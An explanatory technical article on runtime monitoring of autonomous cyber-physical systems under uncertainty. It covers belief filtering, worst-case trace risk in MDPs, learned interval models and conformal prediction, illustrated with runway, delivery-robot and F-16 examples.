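The supremum, sup, is the smallest number that no policy exceeds, and here some policy always reaches it. The policies may choose actions at random and may use the whole history of true states, including everything the sensor hides from the monitor. The monitoring problem is to decide whether R(τ) is above a given threshold λ.

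The number of paths usually grows exponentially with the length of the trace, so the monitor cannot simply add them up. Instead, it usually summarises the trace in an estimate of the current state and updates this estimate after each observation. The estimate must contain different information depending on whether the model has probabilities, unknown choices or both.

### From a set of states to a belief

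If the model has choices but no probabilities, the monitor only needs to track the set of possible states. After each observation, it collects all the states the system could reach in one step from the current set, then removes those that could not have produced the observation. The trace risk is the highest state risk in the set. Each update takes time proportional to the number of transitions in the model.

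In the runway example, the vehicle can be to the right of the runway, on it or to the left, and the plane can be in the far, middle or near zone. The Plane starts in the far zone and the vehicle starts on the right. Suppose the perception module reports "right", then "runway", then "left". Junges and colleagues find that, ignoring probabilities, four states fit these reports. The vehicle may be on the runway or to the left of it, and the plane may be in the middle or near zone. One of these states is the most dangerous in the model, with the vehicle on the runway and the plane about to land. A monitor that tracks only the set of possible states must therefore report the maximum risk, although the vehicle has probably crossed safely.

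With probabilities, the monitor can be more precise. With the policy fixed, the system is a Markov chain seen through noisy observations, that is, a hidden Markov model (HMM). Here the estimate is a belief, a probability distribution over the states the system may now be in. Forward filtering updates the belief b in two stages. It first moves the belief one step ahead through the chain, and then multiplies the probability of each state by the chance that this state would produce the new observation z:

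b′(s′) = obs(s′, z) · Σₛ b(s) · P(s, s′) / N

N rescales the results to add up to 1. The trace risk is the average of r under the new belief.

For the runway, the paper fixes a policy under which the plane moves one zone closer at every step and nobody signals the vehicle to wait. The diagrams in Torfah (2025), in *Runtime Monitoring under Uncertainty in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the probabilities. In the first step, the vehicle drives onto the runway or stays on the right, each with probability 1/2. The plane is now in the middle zone, where the module reports "runway" with probability 3/4 if the vehicle is there and 1/3 if it is still on the right. After the second report, the probability that the vehicle is on the runway is

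(1/2 · 3/4) / (1/2 · 3/4 + 1/2 · 1/3) = 9/13

or about 0.69, which leaves 4/13 for the right-hand side. In the next step, a vehicle on the runway clears it with probability 0.99 and otherwise stays where it is. A vehicle on the right stays there with probability 0.99 and otherwise drives onto the runway. The report "left" then changes the belief as follows.

| Position of the vehicle, plane in the near zone | Probability before the report | Chance of the report "left" | Product | New belief |
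|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.3046 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Runway | 0.0100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00015 |
| Left | 0.6854 | 0.95 | 0.6511 | 0.99985 |

Let the state risk be 1 if the vehicle is on the runway with the plane in the near zone, and 0 otherwise. The trace risk is then 0.00015, whereas the estimate from the set of possible states was 1.

A different trace shows how the filter handles an alarming report. Suppose the module reports "right", "right" and then "runway". After the second report, the vehicle is still on the right with probability 16/19. Before the third, the probability that it is on the runway is only 0.01, as before. In the near zone the module reports "runway" with probability 0.98 if the vehicle is there and 0.05 if it is on either side. The new probability is

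0.01 · 0.98 / (0.01 · 0.98 + 0.99 · 0.05) = 0.165

The report is therefore probably false, even though the module is right at least 95% of the time in this zone. A risk of 0.165 is still far too high for a landing. In the most likely state, which has probability 0.70, the vehicle is still waiting on the right, so a monitor that kept only that state would report no danger. Prevent, an earlier tool that learns an HMM from recorded traces, estimates the most likely trace instead of a belief. Junges and colleagues point out that methods of this kind do not give a conservative estimate of risk.

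Filtering in a Markov chain is efficient because the monitor stores one probability per state and updates them all in polynomial time. Exact fractions can get longer with every observation, but the monitor can round the probabilities up to a fixed precision. The risk estimate is then never too low, although its error grows over time.

### Why unknown choices multiply the beliefs

In an MDP, the monitor cannot observe which actions the system took, and different actions lead to different beliefs. After the reports "right" and "runway", the vehicle is on the runway with probability 9/13 and on the right with probability 4/13. In the calculation above, the plane moved closer in both cases. Suppose instead that it moves closer only if the vehicle is on the runway, and otherwise stays in the middle zone. After the report "left", the belief then gives probability 0.9712 to the vehicle being on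 the left with the plane near, 0.0287 to the vehicle being on the runway with the plane still one zone away, and 0.0001 to the dangerous state.

The trace does not show which of the two beliefs is right, so the monitor has to keep both. It also has to allow for every other combination of choices, because the policy can react to the true state, which the monitor cannot see. If five states are possible and each has four actions, a single belief can lead to 4⁵ = 1,024 new ones after one step, and each of those can branch again at the next step.

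A policy may also choose at random, which makes the set of possible beliefs infinite. A belief over *k* states is a point in a space of *k* − 1 dimensions, and the beliefs that fit a trace form a convex set, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. This set has finitely many corner points. The risk of a belief is a weighted sum of its probabilities, which reaches its maximum over the set at a corner, so the monitor only needs to store the corners. For example, if the probability of a vehicle on the runway could be anything from 0.1 to 0.4, depending on the policy, the worst case is at 0.4.

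The monitor can compute the corners of the next set from the corners of the current one, and it only has to consider deterministic policies. It can delete the resulting points that are not corners. In a small example, Junges and colleagues get six beliefs after an update, one of which is a mixture of the others.

This saves a lot of work on many models, but the number of corners can still grow exponentially with the number of states. The paper proves this with a model of 2*n* + 1 states, made up of a start state and *n* pairs, each with a "low" and a "high" state. From the start state, the system enters each pair with probability 1/*n*, and the policy then chooses the low or the high state. All states produce the same observation, so the monitor cannot distinguish between the pairs or between the states within them. In every corner belief, each pair has probability 1/*n*, all on its low state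 or all on its high state, so there are 2ⁿ corners. For *n* = 20, the model has only 41 states, but the monitor has to store 1,048,576 beliefs.

Junges and colleagues prove that a monitor cannot, in general, delete the corners that currently look safe. For every corner, some state risk makes it the worst one, so a monitor that is not given the state risk needs them all. Even if the monitor is given the state risk, a belief that looks harmless now may become the worst one after a few more observations. In some models, the monitor must keep exponentially many beliefs, because deleting any one of them would make it underestimate the risk of some later trace.

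The monitor also cannot safely round small probabilities down to zero, because there is no general limit on how large the resulting error can get. In the runway example, suppose the monitor deletes the 0.00015 probability that a vehicle is on the runway, and the next observation has probability 0.9 if the vehicle is there and one in ten million if it is anywhere else. The monitor then reports a risk of 0, but if it had kept the small probability, it would report more than 0.999. In the paper's example, the deleted probability is 1/4 and only the deleted state could have produced the next observation, so the monitor would calculate that the observed trace was impossible.

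### Unrolling the model along the trace

The polynomial-time method stores the trace instead of beliefs. It builds a new MDP from the trace, in which the highest probability of reaching a goal state equals the trace risk. The construction has five steps.

1. Split every state that can produce several observations into copies that produce one observation each, and divide the probability of entering the state among the copies.
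2. Unroll the model, which means making a separate layer of states for each position in the trace. All transitions lead from one layer to the next.
3. Divide all the state risks by the largest one if any of them is above 1. Then add a goal and a sink. From a state *s* in the last layer, the system goes to the goal with probability r(s) and to the sink otherwise.
4. Wherever a state's observation differs from the one in the trace, send the system back to the start.
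5. Compute the maximum probability of reaching the goal, over all policies, in any number of steps. This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve in polynomial time.

Step 4 does the work of Bayes' rule. It resembles rejection sampling, a method in which one simulates a system repeatedly and throws away every run that does not match the data. Let *g* be the probability that one attempt matches the trace and ends in the goal, and *k* the probability that it matches and ends in the sink. All other attempts start again, so the probability *x* of eventually reaching the goal satisfies

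x = g + (1 − g − k) · x, and therefore x = g / (g + k)

This is the probability of the goal given that the run matches the trace.

The paper gives a two-state example that can be worked out by hand. The system starts in s₀ or s₁ with probability 1/2 each, the risk is 1 in s₀ and 2 in s₁, and the trace has two observations. Only s₁ can produce more than one kind of observation. To calculate the risk, suppose that s₀ always shows grey, s₁ shows grey or white with equal probability, and the trace is grey, grey. The system never leaves s₁. In s₀ the policy can "wait", which keeps the system in s₀, or "move", which takes it to s₁ with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves it in s₀.

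Step 1 splits s₁ into a grey copy and a white copy. Step 2 makes two layers of three states each. Step 3 scales the risks to 1/2 and 1, and step 4 sends the system from every white state back to the start. If the policy waits, an attempt that begins in s₀ always matches the trace, then ends in the goal half the time and in the sink half the time, which adds 1/4 to each. An attempt that begins in s₁ shows grey twice with probability 1/4 and then always ends in the goal, which adds 1/8 to the goal. The same reasoning for "move" gives the second column.

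| | Wait | Move |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt ends in the goal | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| One attempt ends in the sink | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| One attempt goes back to the start | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| The system eventually reaches the goal | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Trace risk on the original scale | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The trace risk is the larger value, 1.5. Filtering gives the same value, because under "move" the two states are equally likely after the trace and their risks average 1.5. The example also shows why the method needs step 4. Both actions reach the goal with the same probability in a single attempt and differ only in how often an attempt contradicts the trace.

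The unrolled model has at most one copy of each split state per observation, so its size is polynomial in the size of the model and the length of the trace. The unrolling also implies that a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and a step counter can always reach the maximum risk. The optimisation does not have to enumerate the exponentially many corner beliefs, because it only has to find one policy that maximises this risk for this trace.

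Junges and colleagues prove that the monitoring problem is P-complete for thresholds above zero. This means it can be solved in polynomial time but is as hard as any other problem that can, so parallel processing probably would not speed it up much. With a threshold of zero, the monitor only has to determine whether the system could be in a risky state, and one suitable path is enough to show that it could. This version is in the easier class NLOGSPACE.

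The polynomial result is compatible with the fact that it can be PSPACE-hard to calculate whether an MDP reaches a state within a given number of steps. In that problem, a few digits can specify an enormous number of steps. A trace contains an entry for every step, so the input grows with the length of the run.

### How fast were the 2021 prototypes?

Junges and colleagues implemented filtering and unrolling on top of Storm and tested them on three families of models. The first is a more detailed version of the runway example. In the second, a robot moves around a grid with charging stations, and the risk is that its battery runs out within a fixed number of steps. In the third, "Evade", the risk is a collision with another robot. The monitor either sees the other robot's position but not its intended direction (Evade I), or sees the robot only when it is within range (Evade V).

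The experiments used 50 random simulated traces of up to 500 observations for each model, and allowed one second to compute the risk after each observation. They ran on one core of a laptop. Torfah reports how many traces each method completed without exceeding the time limit at any step. The version of filtering in this table does not remove beliefs that are mixtures of others.

| Model | States | Filtering, 100 observations | Filtering, 500 observations | Unrolling, 100 observations | Unrolling, 500 observations |
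|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport A | 20,232 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Airport B | 20,910 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Airport C | 41,820 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 22% |
| Refuel A | 45,073 | 2% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Refuel B | 90,154 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| Evade I | 377,101 | 26% | 4% | 98% | 90% |
| Evade V, smaller | 1,001 | 26% | 26% | 100% | 100% |
| Evade V, larger | 2,161 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 98% |

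Plain filtering failed on every trace for five of the eight models, including one with only 2,161 states. Model size therefore matters less than how many states remain possible after a trace and how much the unknown choices affect their probabilities. In Evade V, for example, the other robot could be in many places when it is out of range.

Deleting the unnecessary beliefs greatly improved filtering. It then worked well on the basic versions of the airport and refuelling models, where the unknown choices hardly affect the belief and the number of corners stays small. Some runs on Evade V still exceeded the time limit. In those runs, the belief covered more than five possible states, and finding the corners of a set gets harder with each additional dimension.

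Unrolling failed differently, as the number of observations grew. It finished nearly all the traces at 100 observations, but only 22% of those for Airport C at 500. One reason is that the unrolled model gets longer with every observation, and the prototype analyses it again each time. A filter that can handle a model does not slow down in this way, because it needs only the latest beliefs. Monitors compiled in advance avoid the repeated analysis.

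The second reason is numerical. A long trace is nearly always improbable, even if nothing unusual has happened. If each of 500 observations had a probability of 0.9, the whole trace would have a probability of about 10⁻²³, and nearly every attempt in the transformed model would go back to the start. Iterative approximation methods can work poorly on such a model. Of the prototype's two solvers, optimistic value iteration, which uses approximation, was usually faster, but exact policy iteration handled the improbable traces better.

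These experiments measured only speed, and they showed that a monitor can compute worst-case risk in time for models with tens or hundreds of thousands of states. The simulator picked actions uniformly at random and generated the traces from the same model that the monitor used, so the model was correct by construction. The experiments therefore did not test how often the monitor's alarms would be useful on a real plane or robot.

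### Which policies should the monitor allow for?

A risk estimate is sound if, given a correct model, it is never lower than the true risk. Taking the worst case over all policies makes the estimate sound even when nobody knows how the system chooses its actions. However, the monitor may then raise alarms because of policies that the system does not follow.

Suppose that the delivery robot's charger has a contact sensor. At each step it misses a docked robot with probability 0.2, and it never reports one that is not there. Once the robot has docked, it stays. The low-battery warning comes on, and two steps go by without a signal from the sensor. Under the specified policy, this could have happened in three ways:

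- The robot went straight to the charger and the sensor missed it twice, with probability 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036.
- It carried on once, then docked, and the sensor missed it once, with probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018.
- It carried on twice, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

The probability that it carried on twice is 0.01 / 0.064, or about 0.16. The risk of lateness is 0.1 in that case and 0 in the other two. The trace risk is therefore about 0.016, below the limit of 0.05.

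A monitor that allows for every policy must account for a robot that always carries on. Such a robot would certainly have produced this trace and would certainly be in the state with a risk of 0.1, so the worst-case trace risk is 0.1 and the monitor raises an alarm. The alarm is unnecessary if the robot is following its specified policy.

But the robot may have drifted to the policy that carries on with probability 0.3. The three probabilities are then 0.028, 0.042 and 0.09, so the probability that the robot has carried on twice is 0.56. It has a 0.3 chance of carrying on again, which makes the true risk about 0.17. The monitor's estimate, based on the specified policy, is still 0.016, less than a tenth of that.

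The worst-case figure of 0.1 is also too low here, because the monitor considered every possible policy only for the steps that had already happened. For future steps, it used state risks computed from the specified policy. The formula of Junges and colleagues accepts any state risk, so engineers who want a sound estimate for an unknown policy must also compute the state risk as a worst case. For this robot, the resulting estimate is useless, because a robot that may do anything may always carry on. The state risk is therefore 1 as soon as the warning comes on, and the monitor raises an alarm at every warning.

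Past good behaviour does not lower the worst-case risk either, because the policies considered may depend on the whole history. One of them goes straight to the charger after each of the first 1,000 warnings and ignores the next. The formula also does not account for how likely each policy was to produce the trace, so a policy that would have produced the observations once in a million runs counts as much as one that would have produced them nearly every time.

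When engineers know the policy and have good reason to trust it, they can fix it in the model. If the policy makes all the open choices, the model becomes a Markov chain, and the monitor needs only a single belief, which it can update quickly. Often the policy makes only some of the choices. At the airport, engineers may know exactly how the plane will fly but have too little data to assign probabilities to the vehicle's movements. They can then fix the plane's policy and leave the vehicle's choices open. The model is still an MDP, but the worst case now covers only the vehicle's choices. If engineers know the probabilities roughly, they can give each one as an interval, and Skurka and colleagues show that the unrolling method still takes polynomial time.

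## What happens when the monitor's model must be learned from data?

The accuracy of the trace risk depends on the probabilities in the model. These must be estimated, and a small error in one of them can make a dangerous trace look safe.

In the runway example, the reports "right", "right" and "runway" gave a risk of 0.165. That figure depends on two rare events, each with probability 0.01: a waiting vehicle drives onto the runway at the last moment, or a vehicle already on the runway fails to clear it. If engineers had set both probabilities to 0.001, the same reports would give a risk of 0.019. At 0.05, the risk would be 0.51.

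Rare events cause the most trouble when engineers use observed frequencies as the model's probabilities. Suppose they record 50 moves by waiting vehicles and 50 by vehicles on the runway. There is a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance that neither rare event appears in the data, in which case the model assigns both a probability of 0. The monitor then computes a risk of 0 even if the sensor reports a vehicle on the runway just before the plane lands.

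One can learn a model that allows for its own errors and use it to compute the risk, or do without a model and train a program to predict violations directly from the trace.

### Intervals instead of single probabilities

*Prevent* (2018) took the first route, for systems where no model is available. According to the dissertation *Predictive Runtime Verification of Stochastic Systems*, the tool learns from independent sample runs, then computes the probability that the current run will break the rule within a limited number of steps. Its test cases were a randomised version of the dining philosophers puzzle, in which processes compete for shared resources, and recordings from the QNX Neutrino operating system's kernel.

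Prevent's HMM stores each probability as a single number, so it does not distinguish an estimate based on 10,000 observations from one based on three. A later version learns rare failures faster by simulating them more often, but Skurka and colleagues point out that this requires a modified simulator in which the failures have a known, higher probability.

Skurka and colleagues replace each transition probability with an interval. They compare a learned monitor with an ideal one, defined as the function from traces to risks that has the smallest mean squared error against the risk of the path the system actually took. If the system is an HMM with known probabilities, forward filtering computes this function exactly. The ideal monitor can still be wrong about a particular run because it uses only the observations. A monitor is cautious if it reports at least as high a risk as the ideal monitor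 on every trace. They want a cautious monitor that is as close as possible to the ideal one on average over traces.

An interval HMM stands for all the ordinary HMMs whose probabilities lie within its intervals. The monitor reports the highest trace risk that any of them gives:

M(τ) = max_H R_H(τ)

If the true HMM is in the set, this monitor is cautious, because the maximum risk over the set is at least as high as the risk under the true HMM, which is what the ideal monitor outputs.

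In the paper's example, the system starts in a blue state. It moves to a safe orange state with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, or to an unsafe orange state with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. After the trace blue, orange, the risk lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and the monitor reports the worst case, 0.3. The calculation also uses the worst case for future steps, so the blue state has a risk of 0.3 before the system moves. The unrolling method can handle intervals because it treats the choice of a probability within an interval like the choice of an action.

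### How data narrow the intervals

The update rule comes from *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022). Each transition that engineers consider possible starts with the interval [ε, 1 − ε], where ε is a small positive number. Skurka and colleagues use domain knowledge, such as the laws of motion, to decide which transitions are possible. Their training data are complete paths from a simulator, including the states that the monitor will not observe at runtime, so the learner only has to count transitions.

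Suppose that the data contain N visits to a state, and that k of them lead to a particular next state. The old interval [l, u] becomes

l′ = (n · l + k) / (n + N) and u′ = (n · u + k) / (n + N)

The strength of the old interval, n, is the number of observations it counts for. The rule keeps a higher and a lower value of n. It uses the higher one if the new frequencies agree with the old intervals and the lower one if they conflict, so that new data corrects a misleading interval faster. Both values then grow by N.

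Suilen and colleagues used ε = 0.0001 and starting strengths of 5 and 10. With these settings, 50 moves without a rare event conflict with the starting interval, since a frequency of 0 lies outside it. So n = 5, and the upper end becomes 5 × 0.9999 / 55, or about 0.091. If both rare events on the runway have this probability and the rest of the model is correct, the trace risk is 0.66. The true risk is 0.165, and the model built from frequencies gives 0. The interval monitor would detect the danger, but it would also abort a landing that was probably safe.

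If the system does not change and the model has the right states, the intervals converge to the true probabilities as the data grow. But the proof that the monitor is cautious requires the intervals to contain the true probabilities whenever the monitor uses them, and the update rule does not guarantee this. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) acknowledges this but reports that the intervals have been sound in experiments.

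The rule can fail in the delivery robot example, where the door sticks on one trip in five. Suppose engineers record 90 trips. If the door sticks on 18 of them, the same settings give the interval [0.18, 0.28]. There is about a 2% chance that it sticks on 10 or fewer, in which case the whole interval lies below 0.2 and the monitor underestimates the risk of a late arrival. There is also a 34% chance that the whole interval lies above 0.2, but this only makes the monitor more cautious.

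Engineers who want a stated error rate can use Hoeffding's inequality, which Suilen and colleagues offer as an alternative. For an error rate γ, the interval extends on each side of the observed frequency by

√(ln(2/γ) / 2N)

With γ = 0.01 and 90 trips, the margin is 0.17, so a door that sticks 18 times has the interval [0.03, 0.37]. To cover 5,557 transitions at once, as in one of the airport models below, engineers could divide γ by 5,557. The margin is then 0.28 even with 90 observations of every state. Intervals this wide would often make the highest possible risk too high to be useful.

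Hoeffding's inequality also assumes that the probabilities stay fixed. The other rule can adapt to a change if engineers cap the strength n, which limits how much old data can outweigh new data. Suilen and colleagues tested this by swapping the probabilities of two actions partway through learning. Their method was the only one to find the best policy both before and after the swap, and it adapted faster with a lower cap. However, capping n slows convergence when the probabilities don't change.

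### Sampling where the risk is uncertain

Ordinary simulation mostly revisits common states. Their intervals soon become narrow, while those of rare states stay wide. Skurka and colleagues therefore choose what to simulate next by looking at the risks the monitor computes:

1. Sample some traces and compute the lowest and highest risk for each one.
2. Stop if the average gap between the two is below a chosen limit.
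3. Otherwise, take the traces with wide gaps and select beginnings of different lengths from them.
4. For each beginning, draw a state that the system could be in at that point, start the simulator there, and record what follows.
5. Update the intervals with the new paths and repeat, keeping the uncertain traces for the next round.

This needs a simulator that can start from any state, which is impossible with a real robot or plane. A variant first checks whether the uncertainty comes from how the system reached its state or from what may happen next, and it performed slightly better on average.

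The benefit of refinement varied between models. In a version of Evade V, it reduced the average distance to the ideal monitor from 0.075 to 0.047 with the same amount of data, and it matched the final result of ordinary sampling after exploring about two thirds as many states. On a small airport model, the distance fell only from 0.014 to 0.012.

### How close did the learned monitors come?

The benchmarks were a game of snakes and ladders with 101 states, two versions of Evade V with 1,001 and 2,161 states, and three airport models with 1,170, 10,760 and 21,520 states. Four of them also had a "coarse" variant that withheld some of the state variables from the learner. Skurka and colleagues ran each method 10 times and tested the monitors on 500 traces, or 200 for the two largest models.

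They compared the interval monitor with two methods that use no model: a simple regression from traces to risks, and a neural network with conformal prediction (a statistical method explained below). Both received as many samples as the interval monitor used.

The comparison covers every alarm threshold from 0 to 1. The area under the missed-alarm curve is the average miss rate over all thresholds, and the area under the false-alarm curve is the average false-alarm rate. These are the results for the smallest airport model.

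| Monitor | Missed alarms, full model | False alarms, full model | Missed alarms, coarse | False alarms, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.725 | 0.164 | 0.713 | 0.167 |
| Interval HMM | 0.713 | 0.174 | 0.675 | 0.197 |
| Regression | 0.748 | 0.165 | 0.754 | 0.172 |
| Conformal | 0.383 | 0.503 | 0.317 | 0.591 |

Even the ideal monitor has a high average miss rate, because it raises hardly any alarms at high thresholds. A learned monitor should therefore have a miss rate just below the ideal monitor's, with few extra false alarms. The interval monitor comes very close to this target on the full model but is further from it on the coarse variant. The missing variables may not be the only cause, because the learner also stopped at a looser limit on the coarse variant (0.01 instead of 0.001).

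Skurka and colleagues conclude that monitors without a model lack accuracy and compromise safety. On these figures, regression does compromise safety, because it misses more than the ideal monitor. The conformal monitor misses far less but raises too many false alarms. If we read the areas as average risks, the ideal monitor reports 0.275 on dangerous traces and 0.164 on safe ones, while the conformal monitor reports 0.617 and 0.503. The conformal monitor's risks are much too high, but they do differ between the two groups. On the coarse snakes-and-ladders model, the conformal monitor reports 0.494 and 0.493, which is no better than guessing.

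Intervals also made a difference compared with an ordinary learned HMM, though average rates don't always show it. On the smaller Evade V model, the ordinary HMM had almost exactly the same areas as the ideal monitor, but it underestimated the risk on nearly half the traces. The interval monitor almost always overestimated it. Most of the underestimates were tiny, so Skurka and colleagues built another model, "unlikely-15", to show that they can be larger. Its 15 sections are increasingly hard to reach, and each has its own trace leading into it. The ordinary HMM was learned from too few samples of the rarest sections and gave some high-risk traces a low risk. The interval HMM had wide intervals there and overestimated the risk instead.

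None of the methods produced a reasonable monitor for the largest models. Every monitor learned on the 10,760-state airport model or on the coarse variant of the 21,520-state one was far from ideal, and learning on the full 21,520-state model did not finish within 12 hours. Skurka and colleagues suspect that they stopped learning too early and that violations were too rare in the samples. The 2021 prototype could compute risks on models of this size and larger when the probabilities were known, so the difficulty here is mainly in learning.

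On the larger Evade V model, a verdict took 1.8 milliseconds with the ordinary HMM, 20 with the interval HMM, 0.003 with regression and 1.6 with the conformal monitor, which ran on a graphics processor. Skurka and colleagues did not try to optimise the interval monitor for speed.

### Predicting violations directly

Conformal prediction measures how wrong a predictor was on past runs and widens its forecasts to match. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, apply it to the robustness values of signal temporal logic. The method works as follows:

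1. Train a predictor, such as a neural network, to forecast the rest of a run from its beginning.
2. Take K further runs that the predictor has not seen. Cut each one off at the same time, forecast the rest, and subtract the actual robustness from the forecast robustness. A positive error means that the forecast was too optimistic.
3. Choose a failure rate δ and sort the errors. Let C be the error in position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
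4. During a new run, subtract C from the forecast robustness. If the result is above zero, report that the rule will hold.

If the new run comes from the same distribution as the past runs, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the K + 1 errors, so it is at most C with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds for any predictor, but a bad one makes C large and leads to more alarms. With 99 past runs and δ = 0.05, C is the 95th smallest error. If C is 0.3 m and the forecast keeps the delivery robot 0.5 m clear of its limit, an error of at most C leaves a margin of at least 0.2 m.

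Lindemann and colleagues tested this on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 750 metres for the next 200 time steps. They used 1,520 runs for training, 5,680 to measure errors and 100 for testing, with δ = 0.05. The error was within the bound in 96 of the 100 test runs, and none of the runs that the monitor classified as safe violated the altitude requirement. In a driving simulator, with only 200 runs to measure errors, the bound held in 95 of 100 runs for each of two lane-keeping controllers.

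An indirect version puts a margin around each forecast state and computes the worst robustness inside the margins. Engineers can then see which part of a rule is at risk. But it divides δ among all the forecast steps, so with 200 steps and δ = 0.05, it needs at least 3,999 runs to get a finite margin, whereas the direct version needs 19.

The guarantee is an average over runs. If the floor is wet in 4% of the robot's runs and the forecast is too optimistic by more than C in all of them, the bound fails in every wet-floor run, but the overall failure rate can still be below 5%. The guarantee also limits the share of all runs that the monitor clears and that then break the rule, which doesn't mean that 95% of cleared runs are safe. If the monitor clears only one run in ten, half of the cleared runs could break the rule without exceeding the 5% limit.

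The conformal method in the 2026 comparison comes from *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2021). It predicts "safe" or "unsafe" from a short series of noisy observations. The classifier takes either the observations themselves or the states that a neural network estimates from them. Conformal prediction then replaces the single label with a set that may contain one label, both or neither, and that should include the correct label at a chosen rate.

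On six benchmarks, including an inverted pendulum and a helicopter, the design that estimates states was more than 99% accurate in most cases. With a target of 95%, the sets included the right label about 95% to 97% of the time. An additional classifier rejected on average about 9% of this design's predictions as uncertain, and 11% of the direct design's. The guarantee assumes that the order of the samples doesn't matter. This is false for successive observations from one run, but Cairoli and colleagues report that the sets still reached the target in practice.

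In all these benchmarks, the measurements were random but the dynamics were deterministic, so each state had one future and one correct label. Skurka and colleagues attribute the method's poor results to this design. This is plausible because in their models the same state can lead to a crash in one run and not in the next, and a single label cannot express a crash risk of 0.3. But they did not test the explanation by trying a conformal method built for random dynamics, such as that of Lindemann and colleagues, so their comparison is evidence against only one conformal monitor. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (2023) describes versions of both designs that predict a robustness value instead of a label.

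### When the deployed system differs from the data

Conformal prediction assumes that the monitored run comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. Engineers often collect the earlier runs in a simulator, and the real system behaves differently. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to cases where the difference between the two distributions has a known limit. One measure the paper uses is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event.

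If this distance is at most ε, the monitor can keep its failure rate within δ by calibrating for a stricter rate of about δ − ε. In one experiment with the F-16, Zhao and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 3 for calibration and 3.5 for testing. With δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.142, the monitor had to use roughly the 94th percentile of past errors instead of the 80th. Over 50 repetitions, the direct method reached the target of 80% only with this correction, while the more conservative indirect versions also reached it without the correction.

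The correction stops working once ε is as large as δ, because C is then infinite and the monitor can never clear a run. The delivery robot's drifted policy carries on with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1, which is a distance of 0.2 at the first decision alone. A monitor with a promised failure rate of 5% therefore has no usable guarantee after the update. Engineers also need to know ε, which Zhao and colleagues estimated from hundreds of runs of the changed system. Nobody has those runs before deployment.

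### Missing variables and unfamiliar runs

Neither approach can make up for a state variable that nobody recorded. Suppose an old battery sometimes dies on the way to the charger, but the model does not include the battery's age. If most of the data come from robots with new batteries, the interval for the probability of this failure will be narrow and low, and more data of the same kind will only make it narrower. The convergence theorem does not apply to such a model. On the coarse version of snakes and ladders, the interval monitor of Skurka and colleagues underestimated the risk on some traces. A conformal guarantee does not require a complete state, but it averages over old and new batteries, so it may fail for every robot with an old one.

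Both approaches also have trouble with runs unlike any in the data. In an interval HMM, a transition that engineers did not list as possible always has probability 0. If they never considered that the door could stick, the model may have no path consistent with a robot standing in front of it, and the trace risk is then undefined. A conformal monitor with δ = 0.05 loses even its corrected guarantee if the door sticks in 5% of runs but never did in the calibration runs, because the total variation distance is then at least 0.05.

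The method of Cairoli and colleagues computes a "credibility" score, which is low when the training data are a poor basis for judging a new input. An operator could treat a low score as a warning that the robot has met something new, but the score does not measure how dangerous the situation is.

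## How is a requirement stated as a probability checked while the policy runs?

The delivery robot's owner requires that at most 1% of low-battery warnings end in a late arrival. As the example of the sticking door showed, no single trace can violate this requirement. The monitor therefore collects evidence from many warnings and raises an alarm once there is strong enough evidence that the rate exceeds 1%.

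Here, each warning is a separate trial whose outcome is clear within three steps. For requirements without a deadline, *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) ends each simulated run once it seems to have settled in a set of states it cannot leave. Like Fischer's monitor, their method uses a lower bound on the transition probabilities to determine this.

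### Why a fixed test fails if one keeps looking

The simplest test fixes the number of warnings in advance. Suppose the monitor waits for 1,000 warnings and raises an alarm if 19 or more end in a late arrival. A robot that is late after exactly 1% of warnings sets off this alarm with probability 0.7%, while the drifted robot, which is late after 2.7% of them, sets it off with probability 96%. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (2017) calls such a test a single sampling plan and describes its strength by α, the highest acceptable chance of rejecting a requirement that holds, and β, the highest acceptable chance of accepting one that fails.

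At ten warnings a day, the owner waits more than three months for the result and will want to check earlier. But each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If the owner tests 100 separate batches of warnings, each at the 1% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, even when the robot meets the requirement.

Repeated tests on a growing total share data, so the chance of at least one error grows more slowly than with independent tests, but it still grows. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) prove that the usual confidence intervals, if recomputed after every observation, can be certain to exclude the true probability at some point. These intervals shrink in proportion to 1/√n after n observations. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the observed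 frequency repeatedly differs from the true probability by more than any fixed multiple of 1/√n, so if the true probability is 1/2, for example, the interval is certain to exclude it eventually.

### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald published a test in 1945 that allows a look after every observation. It compares two rates, the highest acceptable rate p₀ and a higher rate p₁ that the test should detect. For the robot, p₀ is 0.01 and p₁ is 0.027. The monitor keeps a running total that starts at 0, and after each warning it adds

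- ln(p₁ / p₀) = 0.993 if the robot is late
- ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)) = −0.0173 if the robot is on time

The total is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the outcomes so far are under the two rates. In *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026), the test stops and accepts the higher rate when the total reaches ln((1 − β) / α), or the lower rate when it falls to ln(β / (1 − α)). With α = 0.01 and β = 0.05, these boundaries are 4.55 and −2.99.

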